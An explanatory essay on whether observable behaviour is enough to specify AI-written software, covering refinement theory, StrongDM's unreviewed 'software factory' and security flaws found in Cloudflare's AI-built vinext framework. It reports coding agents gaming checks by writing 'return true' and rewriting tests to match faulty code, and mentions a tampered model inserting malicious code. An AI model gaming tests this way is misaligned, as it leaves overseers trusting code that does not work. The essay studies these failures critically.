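# Is observable behaviour enough to specify AI-written software?

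## What does it mean to specify software by its observable behaviour?

A software specification is a statement of what a program must or must not do. A program written to meet it is called an implementation, and the specification is the standard for judging whether the implementation is acceptable. Specifications range from a paragraph of English to pages of mathematical logic. Most describe a program by its observable behaviour, which is what an outsider can see of the program as it runs, such as the output it returns for a given input. Whoever writes the code chooses the algorithm, data structures and programming language.

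Programmers have specified software by its observable behaviour for decades. Someone who calls a sorting routine needs the list to come back in order and rarely cares how the routine did it. This practice matters more now that coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little or no human help, produce a large share of new software. When nobody reads the code, people have few chances to catch a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out.

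### One function, described three ways

A prose specification for a function that sorts a list of integers might be "return the items of the list in ascending order." Anyone can read that, and a coding agent can work from it, but it leaves open whether the function should rearrange the original list or make a new one, and what should happen if there is a word among the numbers. Longer documents have such gaps too. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), researchers had AI build standard utility programs from their published manuals alone, and found ambiguities and omissions in those well-established texts.

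Example tests remove some of the vagueness. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how to tell AI systems what to build, gives two for a sorting function: [1, 3, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], and [1, 0, -5] must become [-5, 0, 1]. A machine can check these instantly, but they don't cover any other list, so a program that just looked up the two stored answers would pass.

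A precondition and a postcondition cover every list at once. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if precondition P is true before program Q starts, postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. For the sorting function, P is that the input is a list of integers. R is that each item of the result is no larger than the next, and that the result holds the same integers as the input, each the same number of times. The second part of R is easy to forget. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general rule on each. Its sample rule for sorting covers only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

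Hoare pointed out that his notation guarantees nothing about runs that never finish. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that the remainder r is less than y and that x = r + y × q, where q is the quotient. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. P{Q}R is still true, so anyone who wants the program to stop has to prove that separately.

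A program that produces the specified output for every permitted input is functionally correct. People now give coding agents all of these forms of specification, alone or combined. The experiments in *Skeleton Coding* (2026) start with a prose task and vary the specification supplied with it, from rules written as event, condition and response to executable tests and contracts on individual functions.

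### Traces, refinement and the observer

Pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to specify a function that runs once and stops. A bank's server keeps running and responding, so the order of events also matters. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) therefore describes a system by sequences of states and treats a specification as the set of sequences it permits. A trace is the record of one run of a program as an observer sees it, usually the inputs and outputs in order, without the internal states in between. The observer may be a user, a test suite or an attacker.

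An implementation refines a specification if the specification allows everything the implementation can do. Lecturers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, write the relation as a set inclusion:

ETraces(M1) ⊆ ETraces(M2)

Here M1 is the program, M2 is the specification, and ETraces is the set of all external traces. Every trace of the program must be among the allowed traces, but the program need not produce every allowed trace. For example, if the specification of a ticket machine permits any unused number, a program that always issues the lowest unused number refines it. A specification that only rules out bad events would also accept a machine that jams after its first ticket. Abadi and Lamport's specifications therefore pair a safety condition, that nothing bad happens, with a liveness condition, that something good eventually happens.

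In a review printed at the front of their report, Jim Saxe compares the arrangement to ordering a circuit. The customer asks for a box with circuit S inside and receives a sealed epoxy brick that contains a different circuit, I. If every behaviour of I produces the same signals on the external wires as some behaviour of S, the customer cannot detect the substitution without breaking the brick open, and by this standard has no grounds for complaint. This makes specifying by behaviour attractive, but the reasoning holds only if the brick interacts with the outside world solely through its wires.

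What counts as observable behaviour depends on the observer. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, explains this with a digital clock that has tape over its minute display. An observer sees only the hour, so a natural specification requires the hour to go up by one at every step, from 12 back to 1. Once the tape is removed, the clock takes many steps in which the hour stays the same, so it violates the specification even though the hour display behaves exactly as before. Lamport fixes this by allowing steps that leave the hour unchanged. With that change (and a liveness condition to keep the clock from stopping), any clock that meets the specification for hours and minutes also meets the one for hours alone. Lamport defines implementation as this kind of implication between specifications.

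With the repair, a specification of the hours allows a minute display or any other extra part. A step that changes only things the observer cannot see also does not affect whether the clock is correct.

### What testing and proof each establish

Testing checks only a sample of a program's traces. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed how small that sample is with the example of a circuit at a Dutch university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, running every one of them does prove it correct.

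Counting how much of the code the tests have run does not close the gap. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, give a one-line example in C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Testing the program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 executes every line and takes both branches, but misses two bugs. The program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = -1, and when x = -1 and y = 0.

A proof covers every input at once, because it reasons about the program's text instead of its results on samples. Dijkstra thought that testers who treat a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, so a convincing case for correctness has to draw on its internal structure. Klein and colleagues produced such a case for seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. They proved refinement, meaning that the C code always follows a high-level specification of what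 the kernel does. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Such assumptions are called a proof's trusted base.

A proof establishes only the property it states. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI generate an online-banking program from a specification and deliberately did not read the code. The central property was that a transfer never changes the total money across all accounts. The proof takes a few lines, showing that one balance falls by the same amount as another rises. But the formal contract that the AI drafted did not require the paying user to own the paying account, so it allowed users to transfer money out of accounts they did not own. The proof still held because these transfers also left the total unchanged. Farchi found the omission by reviewing the contract, and acknowledges that the proofs concern only the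 specification and do not show that the generated code refines it.

### Same answers, different meaning

The choice of inputs can hide a difference as well as the choice of observer can. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security firm, describes a test with a function that adds one to an integer. The author gave the C version to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 and asked for a translation into Python. All three models returned the same code:

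```
int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }          // C

def increment(n: int) -> int: return n + 1      # Python
```

For 5, both return 6. But a C integer has a fixed size, and on most machines the largest value of this type is 2,147,483,647. If the C version adds one to that, the language standard places no requirement on what the program does, so the result might wrap round to a negative number or the program might crash. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python version returns 2,147,483,648.

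In 1969, Hoare described three ways a machine may handle a sum that exceeds its largest integer. It may never complete the operation, stay at the maximum, or start again from zero. The basic laws of arithmetic he listed for non-negative integers hold under all three, and a test that stays below the limit gives the same result under each.

Under the definition of refinement, whether the translation is correct depends on the specification. If the specification is the C standard, any result at overflow is allowed, including Python's, so the translation is a correct refinement. But if another part of the system relies on the wraparound that one particular compiler produced, the translation breaks that part. Trail of Bits similarly argues that no translator, human or machine, can choose correctly without knowing what the original developer expected at overflow. Neither the code nor any test on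 small numbers shows that expectation.

### An upload function in two versions

Testing more inputs would expose the difference between the two increment functions. The function upload(file, key), which later sections return to, is a harder example. It must store the file and return its checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents that lets the caller confirm the file arrived intact. The key is a secret credential that gives the caller access to the storage.

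```
def upload(file, key):        # version A
    store(file, key)
    return checksum(file)

def upload(file, key):        # version B
    store(file, key)
    shared_log.write(key)
    return checksum(file)
```

Version A does only what the specification asks. Version B also writes the key to a log, and anyone who can read the log can use the storage as if they were the caller. Both satisfy the specification. A tester who compares each stored file with the original and checks its checksum would find no difference between the versions, even after trying every possible file and key. We can also prove that both versions store the file and return its checksum.

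In Lamport's terms, the write to the log is a step that leaves everything the caller can see unchanged. Hoare held that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness, so by that principle version B can replace version A. But Hoare cautioned that his rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, meaning changes beyond the result it returns. In a language that permits side effects, someone has to prove there are none before applying the rules.

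If readers of the log also count as observers, the two versions differ in observable behaviour, but the specification still contains no clause that forbids the extra entry. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) advises specification writers to treat whatever they leave undescribed as intentionally undefined, which would make the log entry permissible. To exclude it, the specification would need a requirement such as noninterference (changing the key changes nothing that a given observer can see) or a frame condition (the function may change the file store and nothing else).

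### Who still reads the code

A programmer who read version B would probably notice the extra line, so it matters in practice how often anyone reads such code, and there is a lot of it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, taken between May and July. On average, they attributed about 47% of their previous month's code entirely to agents, and about 22% of them put the share above 80%. Google's chief executive says that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

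Developers still read AI-generated code, but often not closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it joins the main codebase. However, 58% said that they grasp the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests, which cannot distinguish version B from version A. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells code-review tools and has an interest in such findings. In a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software and also has an interest in such findings, most teams said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line (*Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, Help Net Security, 2026).

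A smaller group leaves the code unread on principle, as Farchi did, and some teams even forbid human review. The Trail of Bits essay reports that people at a New York conference for AI engineers repeatedly expressed the belief that developers will soon never need to look at code again.

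## Why do some developers hold that behaviour is enough?

The idea that a specification should not dictate how code is written is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas published a technique for specifying modules, the parts that make up a large program. He held that a specification should give a module's users everything they need to use it correctly, and nothing more. It should also give the implementers everything they need to know about the intended use, and leave the rest to them.

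Parnas (1972) also proposed criteria for dividing a program into modules. The resulting principle, information hiding, is that each module should conceal a design decision that is likely to change, such as how it lays out its data. Programmers working on other modules can't rely on a detail they never see, so the module's owner can change it without breaking their work. *Making Information Hiding Work* (Parnas, 2009) gives an example of what can happen when such a detail is shared. Programmers wrote a data format on a napkin, which they copied and filed. When the format changed, nobody updated the napkin. The components stopped working together, and the cause was very hard to find.

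Parnas tried the approach on a software engineering class. The project had five modules, each assigned to a different group of four students. Each student wrote the whole module alone, using the group's shared specification. This produced four versions of each module, and so 4^5 = 1,024 ways to assemble the program. Parnas reports that 25 of these combinations were tested "and made to work", which suggests that some needed repairs, but Parnas still called the result unprecedented.

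Cunningham points out in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas* that a module in this sense is a work assignment for a programmer or a group. Developers who hand the assignment to a coding agent can apply the same rule and describe what they need without saying how to build it. But Parnas did not claim that users need only the right outputs. Someone who calls the upload function also needs the key to stay private, so a specification that follows Parnas's rule would have to include that requirement.

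### An agent built from 926 words

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (March 2026), Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, tested how much a short behavioural specification can achieve with a modern agent. A language model wrote a 926-word description of a coding agent. The specification covers the command-line options, how the agent handles errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it receives a task, calls tools and looks at the results.

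Monperrus gave this to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to implement the specification in a single Python file. The result worked without any manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification and the same instruction, and it produced a second working agent. In symbols:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Here, s is the specification, and F is the process that turns a specification and an existing agent into a new program. Compiler writers regard a compiler's ability to compile itself as a milestone, and this is the equivalent for coding agents. Monperrus concludes that developers should keep, review and improve the specification, and treat the code as something they can regenerate whenever they like.

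Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words and describing what the program does, not how it does it. A sentence that names a data structure, a library or a language feature is probably too detailed. One test for ambiguity is to give the specification to two engineers, or two language models, and compare the externally visible behaviour of their programs. If the behaviour differs, the specification needs work.

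Both versions of upload would pass that test, because a caller sees no difference between them. Another item on Monperrus's checklist would probably expose the leak. The author should check whether the specification describes every tool call, error condition and interaction with another program's interface in the generated code. But that check requires a person or a tool to inspect the code.

The experiment was small. Monperrus checked both agents by hand against a document that takes less than five minutes to read, and acknowledges that older and smaller models fail at the task. Much of the agents' ability comes from the language model they call, which neither agent had to build. Monperrus says it is an open question whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words, but points to larger projects. In one, an OpenAI team of three to seven engineers built a million-line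 codebase in five months without writing any of it by hand. Another is Attractor, a coding agent from the company StrongDM with a specification of about 34,900 words.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM makes security software that controls who can access a company's systems. In July 2025, three of its staff started a team with the rule that humans must neither write nor review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by StrongDM's chief technology officer at the time, describes the team's "software factory". People write the specifications and the situations the software must handle, and agents write the code and revise it until it passes.

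StrongDM's *Techniques* may be the plainest statement of the view that behaviour is enough. The team treats code like a machine-learning model's weights, millions of numbers that nobody reads, and infers its correctness "exclusively from externally observable behavior." Others work similarly. A post from the software company Atlassian, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Black-box validation*, recommends submitting a job, checking that it starts within 100 milliseconds and confirming that network rules block what they should. Cloudflare relied on tests to build vinext, its version of a popular web framework.

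The StrongDM team soon found ordinary tests inadequate. McCarthy reports that agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which gives the answer "true" whatever the input. If the only test of a permission check were that Alice may open the payroll file, a function that always returns true would pass but would let everyone else open the file too. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code, because the tests were stored alongside the code.

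The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which are descriptions of how a user would work with the software from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, so that the coding agents can't tailor their work to them. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason. A language model judges the runs, and the team calculates a score it calls satisfaction:

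satisfaction = runs likely to satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

McCarthy says the team uses a fraction because much of its software contains AI agents, whose results are hard to mark simply as right or wrong. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, agents keep revising the code until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. But an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. If one run in a thousand exposes a password, satisfaction is still 99.9% when the judge notices, and may be 100% if the judge looks only at what the user receives.

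StrongDM's team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Drive and three other services, because running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would hit usage limits and might trigger abuse detection. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team starts from each service's published interface and unusual cases it has observed, then compares the imitation with the real service until it finds no more differences in behaviour.

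These imitations also let testers see more. A tester who sees only the user's screen would miss a credential that the software posted to a Slack channel, but a simulated Slack can record every message it receives. A simulated log would also expose version B of upload. So a defender of the behavioural view can answer some objections by letting the observer see more. But someone still has to know that the software might write to a log, and think to check it.

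In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer from outside the team, describes visiting in October 2025, three months after it formed, and seeing working demonstrations of the coding agent, the simulated services and a swarm of simulated users. Willison was impressed, but surprised that anyone would build security software this way and doubtful about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room to improve. Willison puts that amount at about $20,000 per engineer per month.

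The demonstrations show that the method can produce working software quickly. McCarthy's account has no figures for defects or security incidents, so readers can't use it to compare the factory with a team that reads its code. Delinea, another security company, has since bought StrongDM. McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for what a conference profile on Sched calls "high-consequence settings."

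### When similar models write and judge the code

Developers were arguing about McCarthy's post the day after it appeared. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* offered a more detailed criticism. When one person writes code and another tests it, they bring different assumptions, so the tester can catch mistakes the author would miss. If similar AI models do both jobs, they may share the same blind spots. Adding more scenarios doesn't fully solve this, because the judge may misunderstand each one in the same way as the author.

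The essay also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that aims for a high satisfaction score may not satisfy users. `return true` was a crude case of this, and subtler ones would be harder to spot. If an access-control system fails because of code that no human has read, it is also unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is legally responsible. A customer who learns that the satisfaction score passed some threshold has no standard for deciding whether that is good enough.

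StrongDM does not appear to have answered the essay directly, but parts of its method are relevant to the essay's argument. Hiding the scenarios makes deliberate gaming harder. It does little about an honest misunderstanding shared by author and judge, since both can make the same mistake without seeing each other's work.

Using models from different companies could help with that. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running log of the models it uses, shows that in February an OpenAI model wrote most of the code and Anthropic's Opus criticised it. In June the team moved most of its coding and review work, including security review, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late September Opus 5.5 was doing the security review and GPT-5.6 was coordinating quality checks. Whether the team used different companies' models for writing and review therefore seems to have depended on which models it thought were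 best. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same public code.

Julien Danjou, a developer who has agents review every change, accepts that reviewers built on the same model share blind spots, but argues in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee* that reviewing is easier than writing. Whoever writes the code has to get everything right at once, while a reviewer only has to find one thing worth a second look. Several reviewers, each told to look for a different kind of problem, are therefore more likely to catch a mistake than any one of them alone.

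Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline* describes a case in which a model wrote code that let any user post in any chat by changing an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model caught the flaw before release. This shows that one instance of a model can catch a flaw that another introduced, although a single case doesn't show how often it would miss one.

However, both developers use reviewing agents that read the code. Their experience supports letting machines take over code review, which is a different claim from observable behaviour being enough. StrongDM's factory may also rely on more than the external behaviour described in its statement of method, because its security review may examine source code, as such reviews usually do.

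### Regenerated code and Hyrum's law

Besides reporting that their methods work, supporters of the behavioural view give several reasons for it. One is that code has become easy to replace. GitLab's *When code is abundant* (2026) argues that for sixty years companies kept old systems alive because rebuilding them was expensive and risky. If an agent can rebuild a program in an afternoon, developers have less reason to study or polish any particular version of it. StrongDM applied this idea when it published Attractor as three documents with no code and invited readers to have their own agents build it.

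Regeneration makes the specification more important because, as Monperrus notes, any error in it passes into every new version of the program. A problem in the tools can spread the same way. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert malicious code into each new copy of itself, with no trace in the source code. Monperrus warns that a tampered AI model could likewise insert malicious code into every program it generates. He suggests using a fixed version of the model and logging each run, but a compromised model that produces correct outputs would pass any check on those outputs.

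Even a faithful new version can cause trouble for users of the old one. Once a system has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody who depends on it, whatever the documentation promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright, who noticed it over years of changing low-level parts of a very large software system.

Suppose the first version of `upload` finishes storing the file before it returns the checksum. The specification doesn't require that order, but callers write programs that open the file as soon as they have the checksum. An agent then regenerates the function so that it returns the checksum first and finishes storing the file a moment later. The new version still stores the file and returns the right checksum, but some of those programs now fail because the file isn't there yet.

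Users also come to expect a level of performance that nobody promised them, according to a passage marco quotes in *Hyrum says that an author does not own their API*. Developers end up providing what the passage calls "bug-for-bug compatibility", in which a new version has to reproduce even the old one's mistakes because users have built around them.

Hyrum's law undermines the claim that any code that meets the specification will do, because users rely on much behaviour that no specification covers. But it also supports close attention to actual behaviour, since that is what affected those users. StrongDM's team seems to have learned this from its simulated services. Willison quotes one of its members, Jay Taylor, who aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that real customers use to connect to each service. Those libraries depend on the service's actual behaviour,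 including behaviour that the documentation doesn't cover.

Some commenters in *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's post, doubted that this could last. One, a former StrongDM customer, predicted that imitations of real services would never be perfect and would keep breaking as those services changed.

### When nobody has time to read the code

Supporters also argue that human review can't keep up. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) writes that generating code, running tests and scanning for known flaws cost almost nothing in a software factory, and that the only expensive step is having a person decide whether a change is acceptable. Agents can produce more changes every month, but people don't read any faster.

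Where review continues, it can become a formality. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an engineer describes approving an agent's change after barely looking at it. The task was to delete an unwanted feature, so little was at stake. But a team that approves everything this way spends time on review without getting much of the protection, and might do better to put that effort into tests.

The best-known counterexample comes from HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for developers. In July 2025 it stopped human review entirely and let agents send code straight to its customers. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* summarises a talk by HumanLayer's co-founder, Dex Horthy, who said that the code then deteriorated, the service suffered outages, and engineers had to debug by hand a lot of code they had never read. The experiment lasted about four months, according to Osmani.

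HumanLayer later developed a product that keeps people involved, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The agents of 2025 were also much weaker than today's. Osmani doubts that better models alone will solve the problem. Good design is much harder to train for than passing tests, because a test returns a result in seconds, while a poor design may take months or years to cause problems.

Advocates of regeneration could reply that code nobody maintains doesn't need to be maintainable, and point out that HumanLayer's agents kept adding to the same code instead of starting again. That reply works for a small program with a complete specification, like Monperrus's agent, but Hyrum's law makes every regeneration of a large product risky.

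Osmani proposes a compromise in which agents' code can go unread where checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to pass with faulty code. People should keep reading the code where a mistake would do serious damage and only a person would catch it. Osmani's examples of code to keep reading include login systems and billing. StrongDM's product, which controls who can access what, seems to belong with them.

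The distinction isn't always clear, though. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes a program that has been in production for months although its developer rarely reviews the code. The program breaks commands into their parts so that an AI assistant can decide which commands need a human's approval. That is a security decision, but the program is unusually well suited to testing because nearly everything the assistant needs from it is in its output.

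Some flaws are hard to find from outside, even for a diligent tester. Another commenter on Hacker News gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the program mistakenly runs it as a database command. The commenter argues that testers are unlikely to try this unless someone who understands the code has told them where to look. Security testers do have standard lists of such attacks, which they can try without seeing any code. But those lists contain only known attacks, and a formal proof would be a stronger check.

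### Leaving room for better implementations

The remaining argument, which is Parnas's own, is that specifying internals rules out better implementations. If a specification requires a particular sorting method, an agent can't use a faster one, even though the change would cause callers no problems. Such requirements also go out of date. Monperrus expects specifications limited to inputs, outputs and conditions to last through many generations of models, while one that names a library would need a rewrite if developers abandoned the library.

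This is a good reason to leave the choice of algorithm open, but not to leave everything else inside a program unspecified. The instruction "Never write the key to a log" excludes version B of upload but still allows any method of storing the file or computing the checksum. StrongDM leaves room for such rules, since it says its staff define "the constraints that matter" before the agents begin, but whoever writes those constraints still has to anticipate that a program might log the key.

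## How could software that passed its tests expose one user's session to another?

Vinext, the web framework that Cloudflare built by relying on tests, passed more than 2,000 of them but could still show one visitor another visitor's private data. A web framework is ready-made code that matches a website's addresses to pages, builds the pages and runs the site's login checks. Vinext imitates Next.js, a popular framework from Vercel, which also sells hosting for Next.js sites. Cloudflare sells a rival hosting service, Workers, where Next.js was awkward to run.

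### A framework rebuilt in a week

In February 2026 one Cloudflare engineer, Steve Faulkner, had an AI model rebuild Next.js on top of Vite, an existing open-source build tool. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes the process. After a couple of hours of planning with Claude, Faulkner had the model write the code and tests for one task at a time, then run the test suite. If everything passed, the code was merged; otherwise the model got the error messages and tried again. The project took over 800 sessions and about $1,100 in AI fees.

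The suite grew to more than 1,700 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 380 tests that operate a real browser. Many came from Next.js's own suite, which in Faulkner's words "gave us a specification we could verify against mechanically." Faulkner made the architectural decisions and often had to correct the model, but said in an interview on Cloudflare TV that AI had written nearly all the code and had also reviewed it, sometimes several times.

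Cloudflare called vinext experimental and warned that it had not yet faced meaningful traffic. Cloudflare also described vinext as a drop-in replacement for Next.js, and CIO.gov, a US government site, was already running it in production.

### What competitors and security firms found

Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, soon announced that the company had found seven vulnerabilities in vinext and reported them to Cloudflare. Two were critical, two high, two medium and one low. Vercel had an obvious interest in making a rival's copy of its product look unsafe, although it offered to help fix the flaws.

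The most detailed public account is *vinext* (2026) by Hacktron, a security firm that ran its AI scanner on the project overnight. The scanner returned 45 findings, and one of the firm's researchers confirmed 24 by hand. Many of the 24 had the same cause, and a few were only matters of code quality. The four findings that the scanner rated critical all involved data passing between requests. Hacktron sells the scanner, so it gains from alarming results, but it also writes that first versions written by human programmers are just as fragile.

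Some of Vercel's findings overlapped with Hacktron's, and Cloudflare began patching within days. On 27 February, Faulkner said the team had already fixed some of the reported vulnerabilities, and advised anyone worried about a production site to use OpenNext, an older and better-tested way to run Next.js on Workers. Hacktron says Cloudflare never acknowledged its reports but did fix the issues. By August, Cloudflare recommended vinext as the way to run Next.js sites on Workers, according to its *Next.js* guide, although vinext was still in beta.

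### One object shared by every visitor

A web server works on many requests at once. When one request has to wait, perhaps for a database, the server switches to another. It must therefore keep each request's data separate, including the session cookie, which the site uses to identify the logged-in user. Anyone who obtains that cookie can usually act as that user.

Vinext used a standard tool for this, AsyncLocalStorage, which offers two methods. One, `run()`, opens a separate store for each request. The other, `enterWith()`, attaches data to whatever code is running at that moment. According to Hacktron, the model chose `enterWith()` because it was simpler and the tests passed. But Workers doesn't support `enterWith()`, so on Cloudflare's own platform the store was always empty. The code had a fallback for that case:

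`return _als.getStore() ?? _fallbackState;`

The two question marks mean "if the left side is missing, use the right side." The right side was a single object that every request shared. If two people visited at the same time, this could happen:

| Step | What the server does | Session in the shared object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts Alice's request | Alice's |
| 2 | Pauses Alice's request to wait for data | Alice's |
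| 3 | Starts Bob's request | Bob's |
| 4 | Resumes Alice's request and looks up the session | Bob's |

Alice then receives a page built from Bob's session. Hacktron reproduced the mix-up on a demonstration site by sending overlapping requests from two invented users.

The tests sent one request at a time, and a lone request always reads its own data from the shared object, so thousands more tests of the same design would have missed the bug. A useful test would run on Workers, where the fallback takes effect, and would force Bob's request to start while Alice's is waiting, because a test that leaves the timing to chance may pass by luck. The failure would be easy to recognise, since Alice's page would have Bob's name on it.

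### A cache that ignored who was asking

A cache keeps a copy of an answer so that the server doesn't have to fetch it again. It stores each answer under a key, and two requests with the same key get the same answer. Anything left out of the key makes no difference to what the cache returns. The two frameworks built their keys from different parts of a request:

Next.js: key = (address, method, headers, body)

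vinext: key = (address, method, body)

The method specifies, for example, whether a request reads or submits data. The headers are extra fields, and one of them, Authorization, carries the credential that identifies the user.

In Hacktron's example, a website fetches a user's profile from an internal service. It passes along the user's Authorization header and has the framework cache the response for 60 seconds. Alice's request and Bob's differ only in that header. Next.js stores a separate profile for each of them, but Vinext stored only one, so if Alice's request came first, Bob received her profile, as did a visitor who hadn't logged in.

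Hacktron attributes the difference to a rule in Next.js. Requests with an Authorization or Cookie header stay out of shared caching by default, and the cache key includes the headers that identify the user. Hacktron says neither the documentation nor the tests recorded this rule, which came from incidents on live websites. Louis Nyffenegger of the security-training company PentesterLab (2026) calls such rules "scars", which people notice only after a rewrite has removed them.

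Part of the rule was in the documentation. Next.js' *Data Fetching, Caching, and Revalidating*, a guide to version 14, lists the cases in which the framework doesn't cache a request. One is a request with an Authorization or Cookie header, but only if an uncached request comes before it on the page. The guide doesn't mention including headers in the cache key, so a developer who followed it closely could still have built a cache like vinext's.

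The source code from a March 2023 change, ijjk's *Fix static to dynamic on revalidate*, shows that Next.js checked for "uncacheable" headers and turned caching off when it found one, unless the developer had set a cache lifetime. Hacktron's example sets one, so under that logic only the cache key would have prevented Bob from being served Alice's profile. The same change added a test that fetches data with an Authorization header. But the test uses a single credential and checks that the page refreshes without an error, so it could not reveal a mix-up between two users.

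Some developers worked out the rule by reading the code and disliked it. In *Cache fetch with Authorization headers*, a GitHub discussion that began in 2023, several people described services that require a login but return the same data to everyone. They wanted one cached copy for all users. Next.js made a separate copy for each credential, which one participant called "a huge oversight." Vinext's cache would have suited them well. The correct behaviour depends on whether the data is personal, which the instruction "cache this for 60 seconds" doesn't specify.

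Guidance for other caches differs on whether to reuse answers to requests with an Authorization header. HTTP Toolkit, which makes tools for web developers, quotes the web's caching standard, which forbids a shared cache from reusing such an answer unless the answer explicitly allows it. Bunny.net, which runs caches for websites, had broken this rule and served one user's data to others. But Cloudflare, in its documentation for another of its caches, tells developers that requests differing only in headers outside the cache key, such as Authorization, get the same stored answer, and that they will usually want this.

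Next.js has since documented how it matches requests. The version 15 reference page for *fetch* mentions "a matching request" without defining a match, but the current page lists address, method, headers and body as the criteria.

A simple test could have checked for this flaw by requesting the profile as Alice, then as Bob, and confirming that the responses differed. The requests wouldn't need to overlap, but whoever wrote the test would have to know that different users must get different responses. If Hacktron is right about the Next.js suite, Cloudflare could have ported every test in it and still missed the problem. Random testing would help only if the tool varied the Authorization header and was given the same rule.

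### Two readings of one address

The third flaw let visitors skip a login check. Web addresses can contain coded letters, each written as a percent sign and a number, which a server has to decode. Vinext decoded each address once and passed the result to the middleware, the code that runs before a page loads and often contains the login check. Another layer then decoded the address again to choose the page.

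The second decoding doesn't change an ordinary address, but an attacker could encode a letter of "admin" twice. After one decoding, the address still didn't begin with "/admin", so the middleware didn't require a login. After the second, the address did begin with "/admin", and the server returned the admin page. According to Hacktron, Next.js decodes the address once and uses the same result at every stage. Hacktron judged the code in each vinext layer correct and attributed the error to the layers using different versions of the address, so testing each layer separately would not have revealed it.

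A test of the whole server with a doubly encoded address would have caught the bug. But adding that one case might not be enough, as the history of another framework, Astro, suggests. GitHub's security advisory *Astro's middleware authentication checks based on url.pathname can be bypassed* (November 2025) describes a similar mismatch between the login check and the router. Astro later decoded addresses repeatedly before the check, up to a fixed limit. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-59731* explains that the router still decoded once more, so an address with enough layers of encoding got past the check.

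A general rule is safer than a list of bad addresses. For every address u,

checked(u) = served(u)

where checked(u) is the path that the login check examines and served(u) is the path that the router uses to choose a page. A property-based test can try this on thousands of random addresses, including some with many layers of encoding. Code in vinext from March 2026 converts the address to a standard form before the check, and a comment says this is to stop encoded letters from bypassing it.

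### Tests that Cloudflare left behind

For some of vinext's other flaws, Next.js already had a relevant test or clearly defined behaviour to copy. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes one such flaw, which the company cubic found with its own AI agents. Next.js 16 lets developers put a login check in a function called `proxy`. In vinext the check worked during development, but the production version silently ignored it because the generated code looked for the function only under two other names.

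Next.js has tests for what happens when a file of this kind lacks the function it needs, but Cloudflare had not copied them. It had chosen tests feature by feature and counted middleware as covered once some middleware tests passed. Cubic, which sells code scanning, sent Cloudflare a fix. Sanglé-Ferrière says the discussion that followed showed that someone needed to go through more than 365 directories of Next.js tests to see what else was missing.

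Hacktron found a similar gap. Next.js runs middleware on every address unless the developer narrows it. Vinext skipped addresses beginning with "/api", where sites often keep the functions that return raw data. A developer who used middleware to check logins and moved a site from Next.js would have lost that check on those addresses without warning. One ordinary request without a login would have revealed the gap.

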